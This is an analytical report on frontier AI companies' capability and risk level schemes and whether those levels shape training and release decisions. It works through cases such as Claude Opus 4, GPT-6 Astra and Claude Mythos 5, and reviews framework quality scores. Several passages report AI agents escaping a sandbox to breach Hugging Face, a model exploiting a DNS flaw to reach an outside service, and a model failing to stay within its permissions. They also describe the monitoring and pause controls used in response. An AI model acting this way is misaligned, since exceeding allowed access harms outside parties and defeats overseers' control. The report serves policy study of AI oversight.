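# Whether Capability and Risk Levels for Frontier AI Are Used in Decisions

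## What the level schemes are and what counts as using one

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced AI models, sort their models into levels by capability or potential harm. A level scheme is an ordered set of these levels, each with duties or safeguards attached. Safeguards include stronger security for a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run), filters against misuse, and limits on who gets access. Developers publish their schemes in frontier safety frameworks, which define the levels and the company's planned response when a model reaches one. Anthropic issued the first framework in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Nine of the twelve frameworks included capability thresholds,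 which describe the abilities that move a model to a higher level.

A company can publish a scheme and assign every model a level without the levels affecting any decision. Whether developers, governments and buyers act on the levels is therefore a separate question. Education offers an older case for comparison. Dozens of countries have adopted qualifications frameworks, which are national or regional schemes that place certificates and degrees on a common scale of levels, and researchers have surveyed who uses them.

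### From a described ability to a decision

On paper, a scheme follows a fixed order. The developer first describes an ability that would worry it. For example, OpenAI, in wording that METR reprints, describes a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat, meaning help beyond what they could get from the tools available in 2021.

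Developers then test the model. To assess the biological risk from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, tested how far it could automate acquiring a pathogen, and scored its accuracy on LAB-Bench, a public benchmark. Testers also have to allow for what other people will build around a model after release, so under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) they add software tools and extra computing time to the model. Google also sets "alert thresholds" a little below its levels, so that a model does not pass a level unnoticed between rounds of testing.

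The company then assigns the level. Scores inform that judgement but don't settle it, and Google says its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". Each level calls for certain safeguards, and once these are in place the company decides whether to continue training or release the model. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Google refers only to "the appropriate governance function". A government may also permit or restrict the model, and a customer may buy it, but both start from the level the company assigned to its own product.

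### The main schemes in their current form

OpenAI's scheme has the fewest levels. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at High could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits OpenAI to not deploying such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model at Critical could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then also have safeguards in place during development. The same level can require different safeguards in different areas. According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, High in biology triggers security controls plus misuse safeguards for outside release, whereas High in self-improvement triggers only security controls.

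OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was coming. OpenAI still uses the framework's labels. On 1 September 2026, its *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first model at Critical in cybersecurity. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that in November the company gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, and released it only to vetted customers.

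Google DeepMind's levels are mostly separate thresholds that trigger a response, rather than steps on a single scale. A Critical Capability Level is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in some foreseeable way. Google has one such level each for weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation, and two for machine-learning research. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels, which cover harm that is significant but not severe. Before general release, a model that reaches a Critical Capability Level needs a safety case, which is a reviewable argument that the risk has been reduced to an acceptable level. Google also recommends a grade of security for the model's weights at each of these levels.

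Microsoft rates each tracked capability as low, medium, high or critical. METR quotes these capabilities as offensive cyber operations, advanced autonomy (which includes AI research), and help with weapons of mass destruction.

Anthropic's best-known label, the AI Safety Level (ASL), has changed its meaning more than once. Anthropic's first policy tied levels of capability to required protections, and the company promised to pause if it could not put the next set of protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. At first, the term ASL covered both models and protections. From October 2024, it meant only a package of safeguards, and a separate list of capability thresholds determined when Anthropic needed the next package. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 under that arrangement, and the model's system card (the technical report that accompanies it) records deployment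 under the AI Safety Level 3 Standard.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "ASL" only as a name for protections the company already maintains on existing models. For future capabilities, Anthropic no longer lists controls in advance, which it now considers "overly rigid", and instead calls for a strong argument that the risk is low. The policy therefore has no predefined ASL-4 package that would take effect at a later threshold.

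The policy now has four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and the others concern misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. Anthropic's 2026 system cards label the weapons thresholds CB-1 (known kinds of weapon) and CB-2 (novel kinds). In July Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, and the later Claude Opus 5.5 also fell short of Anthropic's higher thresholds. For models with CB-1 capabilities, Anthropic says it plans to maintain or improve on its ASL-3 protections, an older term that here refers to a set of safeguards.

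The table compares the schemes on chemical and biological weapons, paraphrasing each one. The OpenAI and Microsoft entries are based on the excerpts in METR's comparison.

| Scheme | Level | Ability described |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Helps novices with a basic relevant background create known threats |
| OpenAI | Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the work itself through connected equipment |
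| Google | Tracked | Helps actors with low to medium resources, with a material risk of significant harm |
| Google | Critical Capability Level | Helps the same actors, with additional expected harm at severe scale |
| Microsoft | Medium | Gives a PhD-level expert some help with a known threat |
| Microsoft | High | Gives an expert meaningful help with a novel threat, or a medium-skilled person with a known one |
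| Microsoft | Critical | Gives an expert meaningful help with a highly dangerous novel threat, or significantly lowers the barriers to a known one for a low-skilled person |
| Anthropic | CB-1 | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make and deploy weapons with catastrophic potential |
| Anthropic | CB-2 | Substitutes for the scarce specialists whom novel weapons would otherwise require |

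Level names are not equivalent across companies. A model that lets a barely trained person produce a known biological or chemical agent is High on OpenAI's scale and quite possibly Critical on Microsoft's.

### Capability, risk and compute

A capability level describes what a model can do, not counting the safeguards around it. A risk level is an estimate of how likely harm is and how bad it would be. Aviation regulators can work with risk directly, setting an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, because they have long records of how aircraft fail. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the developers' industry association, gives AI developers' lack of such records as one reason risk thresholds are hard to set. It presents capability thresholds, the most common kind, as a workable compromise. Capability thresholds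 leave out context, though, and the same ability can matter a great deal or very little depending on who gets access and how they use it.

Both kinds of level can appear in one document. In the Claude Opus 5 system card, CB-1 is a capability level, while the "very low" that Anthropic assigns to the model's overall alignment risk is a risk level. Microsoft mixes the two by describing a capability as being at a "high" risk level. Google separates them, assessing first inherent risk, which ignores safeguards, and later residual risk, which takes them into account. Signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI define systemic risk tiers, which are levels for judging whether a risk is acceptable, and may base them on a combination of capabilities and risk estimates. A model with good safeguards can have a high capability level and a low risk level, so a "High" capability level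 doesn't by itself tell a buyer that the model is unsafe.

Compute thresholds are cruder and much easier to check. A compute threshold is a legal cut-off in the number of calculations used to train a model, such as 10^25 or 10^26 operations, and a developer knows this number without testing the finished model. It is an unreliable proxy for danger, because better algorithms can produce a dangerous model below the threshold, and a large model above it may have only benign abilities. The Frontier Model Forum recommends using compute as at most a first filter. Crossing the threshold may trigger legal duties, but it doesn't show what the model can do.

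### What counts as use

People call a scheme "in use" when any of four things has happened. The weakest is formal adoption, when a body with authority over the scheme publishes or enacts it. The second is assignment, when someone puts a particular model at a level. The third is citation, when a decision-maker mentions the level in explaining a decision. The fourth is use in a decision, the strict sense, which requires that the level changed what the decision-maker did or had a duty to do; a company could adopt a scheme, assign levels and cite them for years without this happening.

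Four questions separate these cases:

1. Did someone assign a level before the decision?
2. Did the decision-maker cite it?
3. Did a duty follow that someone had stated in advance?
4. Would another level have led to a different decision?

The answer to the fourth question determines whether a level was used. A decision includes its conditions, so releasing a model with filters and releasing it without them are different decisions. The other three questions are needed because nobody can directly observe what would have happened at another level. A level assigned after the decision can only justify it. A citation suggests that the decision-maker at least knew the level, but a level can also be used without being cited, as when purchasing software hides every model above a certain level. A duty written down beforehand is better evidence because it specifies what a different level would have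 required. The strongest evidence is that a decision-maker treated otherwise similar models differently when their levels differed, or changed course when a level changed.

A company can act on a level before formally assigning it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. The formal designation followed on 1 September. Anything OpenAI did between those dates because of the rating rested on a provisional level. It seems reasonable to accept a provisional level under the first question if the company recorded it at the time.

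To illustrate the test, suppose a bank is choosing between two models to search its own software for security flaws. The first developer follows OpenAI's scheme and rates its model High in cybersecurity. The second follows Anthropic's and reports CB-1 but not CB-2. The bank's risk committee receives a memo that quotes both ratings and buys the second model because it costs less.

The committee cited the levels but did not use them. The first two answers are yes, because the developers assigned both levels before the purchase and the committee cited them. The third is no, because the duties that come with High fall on the developer and the bank had no rule of its own that mentioned levels. The fourth is also no, because the second model would have been cheaper whatever the rating on the first.

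Suppose instead that a year earlier the bank had adopted a rule that any model rated High or above in cybersecurity must run on an isolated network. This time the first model is cheaper on its own, but the isolated network makes it more expensive than the second, so the committee buys the second. The answer to all four questions is yes, and the level determined the purchase.

The level may have led the bank to a bad decision. Anthropic's current table of thresholds has no row for cyber attacks, so the bank's rule did not cover the second model, even though that model might be just as capable of breaking into a network as the first. CB-1 concerns weapons that have no bearing on the bank's software. The test detects whether a level was used, even if using it was a mistake.

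Suppose instead that the High rating led the first developer to add filters, the filters blocked the bank's legitimate security tests during a trial, and the bank rejected the model without looking at the rating. This counts as use by the developer but not by the bank, because the rating affected the bank only through the product. If such indirect effects counted, every customer of a filtered model would be a user of the scheme.

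### The adoption gap

Uptake is the extent to which a whole group, such as banks or regulators, uses a scheme in its decisions. The adoption gap compares uptake with formal adoption as a difference of two shares:

adoption gap = (bodies that have adopted a scheme ÷ bodies that could have) − (intended users who use it ÷ all intended users)

The first share is easier to find. Twenty companies had promised to publish frontier safety frameworks under commitments that began at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and by METR's count twelve of them, or 60 per cent, had done so by December 2025. The share drops to 45 per cent if only the nine frameworks with capability thresholds count. Suppose, for illustration, that a survey of 200 banks found 30 whose purchases passed the four-question test. Uptake among banks would be 15 per cent, and the gap between adoption and uptake would be 45 percentage points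 if all twelve frameworks count, or 30 if only the nine do.

The two shares are calculated over different populations, so the gap between them does not measure how many adopters have failed to follow through. The gap also widens whenever another company publishes a framework, even if no bank changes its behaviour. It depends heavily on who the intended users are, so anyone who reports an adoption gap has to name them first. Developers write these frameworks primarily to govern their own decisions, and on that reading a bank that ignores the levels is no evidence of failure. The Frontier Model Forum presents thresholds as a means for developers, deployers and regulators to address hazards before they materialise. That description covers a bank that deploys a model, but it is a stretch to include an insurer or an investor.

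## How developers use their own levels when they train and release models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say publicly that they use a model's level in decisions about training and release. They differ in who reports the level to the final decision-maker and in how free that decision-maker is to disregard it. OpenAI has published its procedure in the most detail.

### Who tests, who proposes the level and who decides

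OpenAI runs automated tests on every model that its framework covers. Before testing, it sets an "indicative threshold" for each test, which is a score that suggests the model may have reached one of the framework's levels. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, since a determined attacker might get past the public version's refusals. If doubt remains, the company can order a "deep dive", in which experts might try to misuse the model or an outside group might run laboratory studies.

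The Safety Advisory Group receives the results in a Capabilities Report. It can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a deep dive. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report on how severe harm could still occur and the evidence that the protections work. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or proposes stricter conditions, and the chief executive or someone he designates makes the decision.

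The group has less power than this sequence suggests, because a level at OpenAI is only advice until one executive accepts it. Under OpenAI's rules, the leadership appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms. The leadership can reject the group's recommendations, and it can also decide without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision afterwards.

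For major launches, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results in each area and its reasons for releasing the model. For models beyond the High level, it also promises to publish information about safeguards. It may redact or summarise any of this to protect safety or intellectual property.

Anthropic now organises the decision around a periodic report instead of a single release. Every three to six months, its experts draft a Risk Report covering all its publicly available models and the riskier models it uses internally. After colleagues criticise the draft, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it and decide on any training or release plans that depend on it. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic needs approval from both bodies only when it justifies going ahead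 largely on the ground that other companies' models already pose the risk. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis of any new public model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

Anthropic commits to delaying development only if it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. When a model crosses a threshold in other situations, Anthropic commits to having protections in place, setting goals for better ones and explaining its reasoning. Anthropic says it can still choose to pause at any time.

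Google DeepMind doesn't name the people who write its safety cases or the people who accept them. Google publishes test results with a model, but outsiders can't tell who had the power to overrule those results.

Since the summer of 2026 OpenAI has added controls that apply to models at every level. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that structured safety documentation should come before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding success at tasks, and is the stage at which models learn to act with tools.) By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before outside release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which says that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these determinations. The Insider's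 *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reported that every job in which a model acts as an agent, carrying out a task by itself, now needs an approved safety justification. These controls may well be better than levels, but because every frontier model has to pass them, they don't show whether a model's level affected decisions.

### Levels assigned as a precaution

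Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under ASL-3, a set of safeguards it had not used before. It said it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though it had not established that the model had done so. It had ruled this out for every earlier model. In one of Anthropic's trials, volunteers drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet.

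The policy in force at the time helps to explain the choice. Anthropic could deploy a model under the lighter ASL-2 standard if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. It could also deploy a model that had passed a threshold if the ASL-3 safeguards were in place. A model that was near a threshold but not demonstrably over it fitted neither description, and Anthropic treated Opus 4 as if it had passed the threshold.

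The level led Anthropic to filter the model's inputs and outputs for requests about such weapons, with exemptions for trusted users, and to tighten security around the model's weights. On the same day, it released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as the subject offers, because one company applied the same policy to two models on the same day and protected them differently. However, a company with no levels might also have guarded its stronger model more carefully. Anthropic had also made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet eight days before the release, by excluding sophisticated insiders from the attackers it has to stop, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026).

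OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks on its own virtual computer. It treated the product as High in biology and chemistry, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI later recalled that it had expected the rating and had described its preparations in June. Some of the protection would have existed anyway, since the company already ran a monitor for biological risks on o3 and o4-mini, which it had rated below High, but the High level probably made the safeguards stricter and compulsory.

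OpenAI first applied its High level in cybersecurity to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it released on 5 February 2026. It again said that it could not rule the level out. The model did well in hacking contests, exploit tests and simulated networks, but OpenAI considers good results on these tests necessary but not sufficient for High. OpenAI redirected risky-looking requests to an older model and offered vetted security professionals fuller access.

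Proving that a model lets novices make a weapon would require watching novices make one, so developers use substitutes such as written plans, quiz scores and parts of a laboratory procedure. Low scores on these are good evidence that a model is far from the threshold, but high scores are much weaker evidence that it has crossed, because real attackers face obstacles that the tests leave out. A model that keeps improving will therefore spend some time in a wide range where its developer can't show whether it has crossed the threshold.

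Under its rules, OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because other people may later get more out of the same model with better tools. It also starts work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. Filters take time to build, and a company that waited for proof could end up with a finished model and no safeguards.

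A false alarm does some harm, but the harm is limited. Filters block some legitimate work, and monitoring uses computing power. OpenAI put the overhead of its newer monitoring system at roughly 20 per cent of the inference compute (the computing power used to run a trained model) that it monitors. Missing a threshold could do far more harm. Companies may also have a self-interested motive for precautionary ratings, which earn them credit for caution without declaring that their products are dangerous, and which they can lower later.

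Companies don't always choose the higher level when they are in doubt. In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed AI R&D-4, then its threshold for automating entry-level AI research. It determined that the model had not, but admitted that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. By the logic Anthropic had applied to Opus 4, that uncertainty seems like a reason to assign the level. Anthropic instead published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Crossing the threshold would have required a similar document that identified the main risks of misalignment and explained how Anthropic had reduced them. The promise therefore led Anthropic to do much of what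 the level would have required.

### Astra and the first Critical rating

GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented case of a developer using a level to make decisions, partly because OpenAI published its suspicion that the model was Critical in cybersecurity before it had reached a conclusion. OpenAI formed that suspicion on the night of 6 August 2026, after several days of internal tests. The next day it announced stricter security for its more capable models and paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

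The 7 August finding also changed how OpenAI monitored the model. OpenAI already required monitoring for every reinforcement learning run and evaluation that gave tools to a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated High. It explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools after finding that Astra might be Critical. If a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

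The final evidence was much stronger than anything behind the earlier ratings. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent, high-severity flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took control of the computer running it. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary account administrator rights.

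In its formal designation on 1 September, OpenAI said that the model had crossed the threshold. Previously, it had said only that it could not rule this out. OpenAI released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

At release, OpenAI limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model, the public version refused 91.5 per cent of prohibited requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A further monitor checks for unauthorised actions by the model itself. When this monitor pauses a task, a ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the programming interface stops. OpenAI warned that some of the tasks it stopped would be legitimate and unrelated to security, as Axios' *OpenAI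 to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported.

OpenAI did not quite follow its own written rule. For cybersecurity, its April 2025 framework requires it to "halt further development" at Critical until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI halted only the Astra work that did not meet its new controls. The controls it announced on 7 August count as that specification only on a generous reading, because later that month the company was still deciding what standard its largest training runs had to meet. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical thresholds. It announced a rewrite on 18 August, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that models were by then already "approaching or reaching" those thresholds.

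Even so, the level led OpenAI to add monitoring, stop some work and limit what customers could do. It delayed the release only modestly, as the launch came 27 days after the first suspicion. The system card's log (OpenAI, 2026) also notes a 29 September appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, so the company extended its Critical model to a more autonomous product within a month of launch.

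CNA reported that GPT-6 Cyber was also rated Critical and limited to vetted customers. It is harder to tell how much the rating contributed to that restriction, because a company might well keep a model built specifically to find and exploit security flaws from the general public even if it were rated only High.

### Mythos 5 and the CB-2 threshold

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. These two findings may leave readers unsure what CB-2 is meant to cover.

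In the July text of Anthropic's policy, a model crosses the CB-2 threshold when it can functionally replace scarce human expertise. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from leading programmes, which would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The model would have to enable this team to carry out a whole weapon project, from design to dissemination, without that specialist. The weapon would have to be capable of causing an event at least as bad as COVID-19. Anthropic compares the team with one that has only the best AI of 2023.

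Suppose the model halves the time such a team needs for most steps, but the team still can't finish without hiring one of those specialists. The model would then have helped the team significantly without replacing the specialist, so both of Anthropic's statements about Mythos 5 could be true.

The novel-weapons threshold may be in the wrong place, because a model can raise the danger without replacing a specialist. A model that speeds up a capable team's work does so even if the team still has to recruit someone, and an attacker who already employs a specialist benefits without needing the model to replace one. In March 2025 Anthropic added a different threshold, for models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes. The finding on Mythos 5 would have come much closer to meeting that threshold. Anthropic revised the novel-weapons threshold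 again on 26 May 2026, two weeks before it published the system card, and said that the new wording better tracked the threat it was worried about. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't show that Anthropic moved the threshold to keep Mythos 5 below it, because a company learns most about where to set a threshold when it has a model close to one.

A finding that Mythos 5 had crossed the CB-2 threshold would probably have changed less than the names of the levels suggest, and would not by itself have blocked a release. At CB-2, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses, and to send policymakers advice on detecting the most worrying threats. The finding would therefore have widened the filters, unless Anthropic had already widened them. Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole, including security at roughly the fourth of the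 five levels defined by the research organisation RAND, but does not commit itself to following that recommendation.

### Restrictions and pauses on other grounds

Anthropic imposed its most conspicuous restriction without relying on a level. In April 2026 it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic stated in the system card that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy. This is consistent with the policy, since none of its four thresholds covers cyber attacks. Under OpenAI's scheme, Anthropic might have recorded the same restriction as a result of a High or Critical rating.

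OpenAI's first training pause followed an accident in July 2026, when its agents escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, during a hacking test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An unreleased model, not Astra, was responsible, and Constantin reported that OpenAI was not monitoring it. The company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and the training runs it considered most dangerous. When OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system, the system raised an alarm at the point about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

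OpenAI immediately paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its explanations of the two-week pause differ. On 18 August it gave two reasons for slowing down, the Hugging Face incident and the possibility that Astra was Critical. On 1 September it described the pause as a response to the incident and said the purpose was to harden its training infrastructure. The second explanation fits the measures better, since companies isolate networks and expand monitoring in response to agents getting out. I expect OpenAI would have paused even if it had given Astra a lower rating.

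Both the incident and Astra's capability level gave OpenAI reason to hold its largest planned training run. The hold affected future versions of Astra and lasted until 28 August, well after the company had begun to treat Astra as possibly Critical. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for models that have reached Critical or that the company forecasts will reach it, so the level was a sufficient reason for the hold. OpenAI has not said which of the two reasons would have been enough on its own.

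On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training exploited a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and reached an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and an employee began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. OpenAI paused because of what a model had done, and the flaw in its network would have existed whatever the model's rating.

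OpenAI has since argued that the suspension put it at a competitive disadvantage. It cited the decision as an example of choices it has to make without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any safety incidents. That statement does not give the reason for the delay, so a capability or risk level may or may not have played a part.

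OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model did not reliably stay within what it was permitted to do in internal tests. On 18 November the company listed it among the models it holds back when it needs "more time to meet our safety standards", and did not cite a capability or risk level as a reason.

A level may still have played a part. OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment for any model at High or Critical in any of its three areas, and a successor to Astra would presumably inherit Astra's Critical rating. A model that ignores the limits of its authority would struggle to satisfy the framework. But OpenAI seems unlikely to release an agent that exceeded its permissions, even one that was bad at hacking. Since September the company has also required evidence of alignment throughout frontier training, under guidelines that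 mention no particular level. The alignment tests seem to be the actual reason, but the public record can't settle it.

### The four-question test applied

The table applies the test to fourteen decisions. "Probably" means the evidence is indirect, and "unclear" means published accounts support either answer.

| Decision | Level assigned before? | Level cited? | Duty stated in advance? | Different decision at another level? |
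|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4: ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025 | Yes, as a precaution | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT agent: High safeguards in biology, July 2025 | Yes, as a precaution | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| GPT-5.3-Codex: High safeguards in cybersecurity, February 2026 | Yes, as a precaution | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Claude Opus 4.6: sabotage report, February 2026 | Yes, as not crossed | Yes | Yes, but not tied to the level | No |
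| Claude Mythos Preview: restricted access, April 2026 | No level for cyber attacks | No | No | No |
| Claude Mythos 5: treated as below CB-2, June 2026 | Yes, as not crossed | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| OpenAI: two-week training pause, summer 2026 | Unclear | In one of two accounts | No | Probably not |
| Astra: paused work and added monitoring, August 2026 | Yes, provisionally | Yes | Yes, partly followed | Yes |
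| OpenAI: hold on largest training run, August 2026 | Yes, provisionally | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra: release with limits, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI: 11-day pause, September 2026 | Unclear | No | No | No |
| GPT-6.1 Astra: release shelved, autumn 2026 | Unclear | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| GPT-6 Cyber: vetted customers only, November 2026 | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
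| Anthropic: six-week training delay, autumn 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Five of the fourteen cases count as use of a level in a decision, three clearly and two probably. Four do not count, and five remain unclear. The companies cited a level in eight cases, so counting citations somewhat overstates how often levels were used in decisions.

In all five uses, the level determined which filters, monitoring, security and access limits a company applied when it developed or released a model. The level did not keep a finished model off the market for long in any of them. Companies withheld three finished models from the general public, but they gave reasons other than the level for Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra, and the level's effect on the decision about GPT-6 Cyber is unclear. The company-wide pauses followed accidents. Developers seem to use levels to decide how to release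 a model, but so far they seem to have decided whether to release one, or whether to stop training, mostly on the basis of what the model did in tests or in an accident.

These counts do not estimate how often developers use their levels, because companies choose what to publish and rarely announce that a level changed nothing. If OpenAI's leadership had overruled the Safety Advisory Group, or quietly decided that a model fell just short of High, the public might never hear of it. The counts can also miss cases where a level did affect a decision. A company might drop a project early because staff expected the model to reach a level for which they did not yet have safeguards. OpenAI's promise to publish covers major launches, so the public would probably learn little about abandoned work.

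There could be many unseen decisions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges in the state's lawsuit against OpenAI that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Many of the incidents may have been minor, but the table contains only two pauses that followed incidents. If even a tenth of the 80 led somebody to stop or restrict a model, the table is missing most of those decisions.

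Outside assessors may fill some of the gaps. In November OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire work inside the company. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Those messages could show whether someone brought up a level and someone else ignored it. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

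The sample has two further weaknesses. All fourteen decisions come from two companies, and four of them concern Astra or its successors, so a single summer at OpenAI accounts for much of the pattern. The companies also write their own explanations, usually after the decision. OpenAI published two accounts of its summer pause, two weeks apart, and only the first cited a level.

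## Whether the published frameworks are precise and stable enough to rely on

A bank that isolates every model rated High in cybersecurity is relying on the developer's framework, which the developer can change. The bank needs a measurable threshold, or the rating will depend on who judges the model. It also needs to know what the developer must do at that level, because it may need fewer precautions of its own if the developer strictly filters misuse. The developer should name the person who decides and state whether that person can set the level aside. Someone outside the company should check that staff followed the procedure. The developer also has to announce changes, or the bank may keep applying its old rule to a label that now covers different models.

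### How twelve frameworks scored

The most detailed assessment of the texts is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI. It scored all twelve frameworks that companies had published under the Seoul commitments against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them (which includes setting thresholds), treating them with safeguards, and governing the people who decide.

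A framework scores 0 per cent on a criterion if it does not address the subject, 50 if it covers the subject moderately well but with important gaps, and 100 if nobody could reasonably ask for more. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). One researcher scored three of the groups and a second scored governance, then two others reviewed every score for consistency.

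The scores were low, with a median of 18 per cent. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and OpenAI second with 33. G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, got 24, though the paper discloses that SaferAI helped write its framework. Meta got 21, Google DeepMind got 20, and Cohere came last with 8.

A company that copied the best provision on each criterion from the twelve frameworks would score 54 per cent, three times the median. This composite can score higher than any real framework because companies do well on different criteria. But even the composite would miss almost half the marks, so the bank can't solve its problem by choosing the developer with the best document.

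The gap between the composite and the median is widest in governance (75 against 20) and narrowest in risk analysis (39 against 17). Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI companies could adopt risk committees and internal audits now, because banks and nuclear operators developed them long ago. Setting a measurable limit on the risk from a frontier model is harder, and it may be that nobody yet knows how. They also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, which seems a reasonable explanation for missing measurements but a poor excuse for not having auditors.

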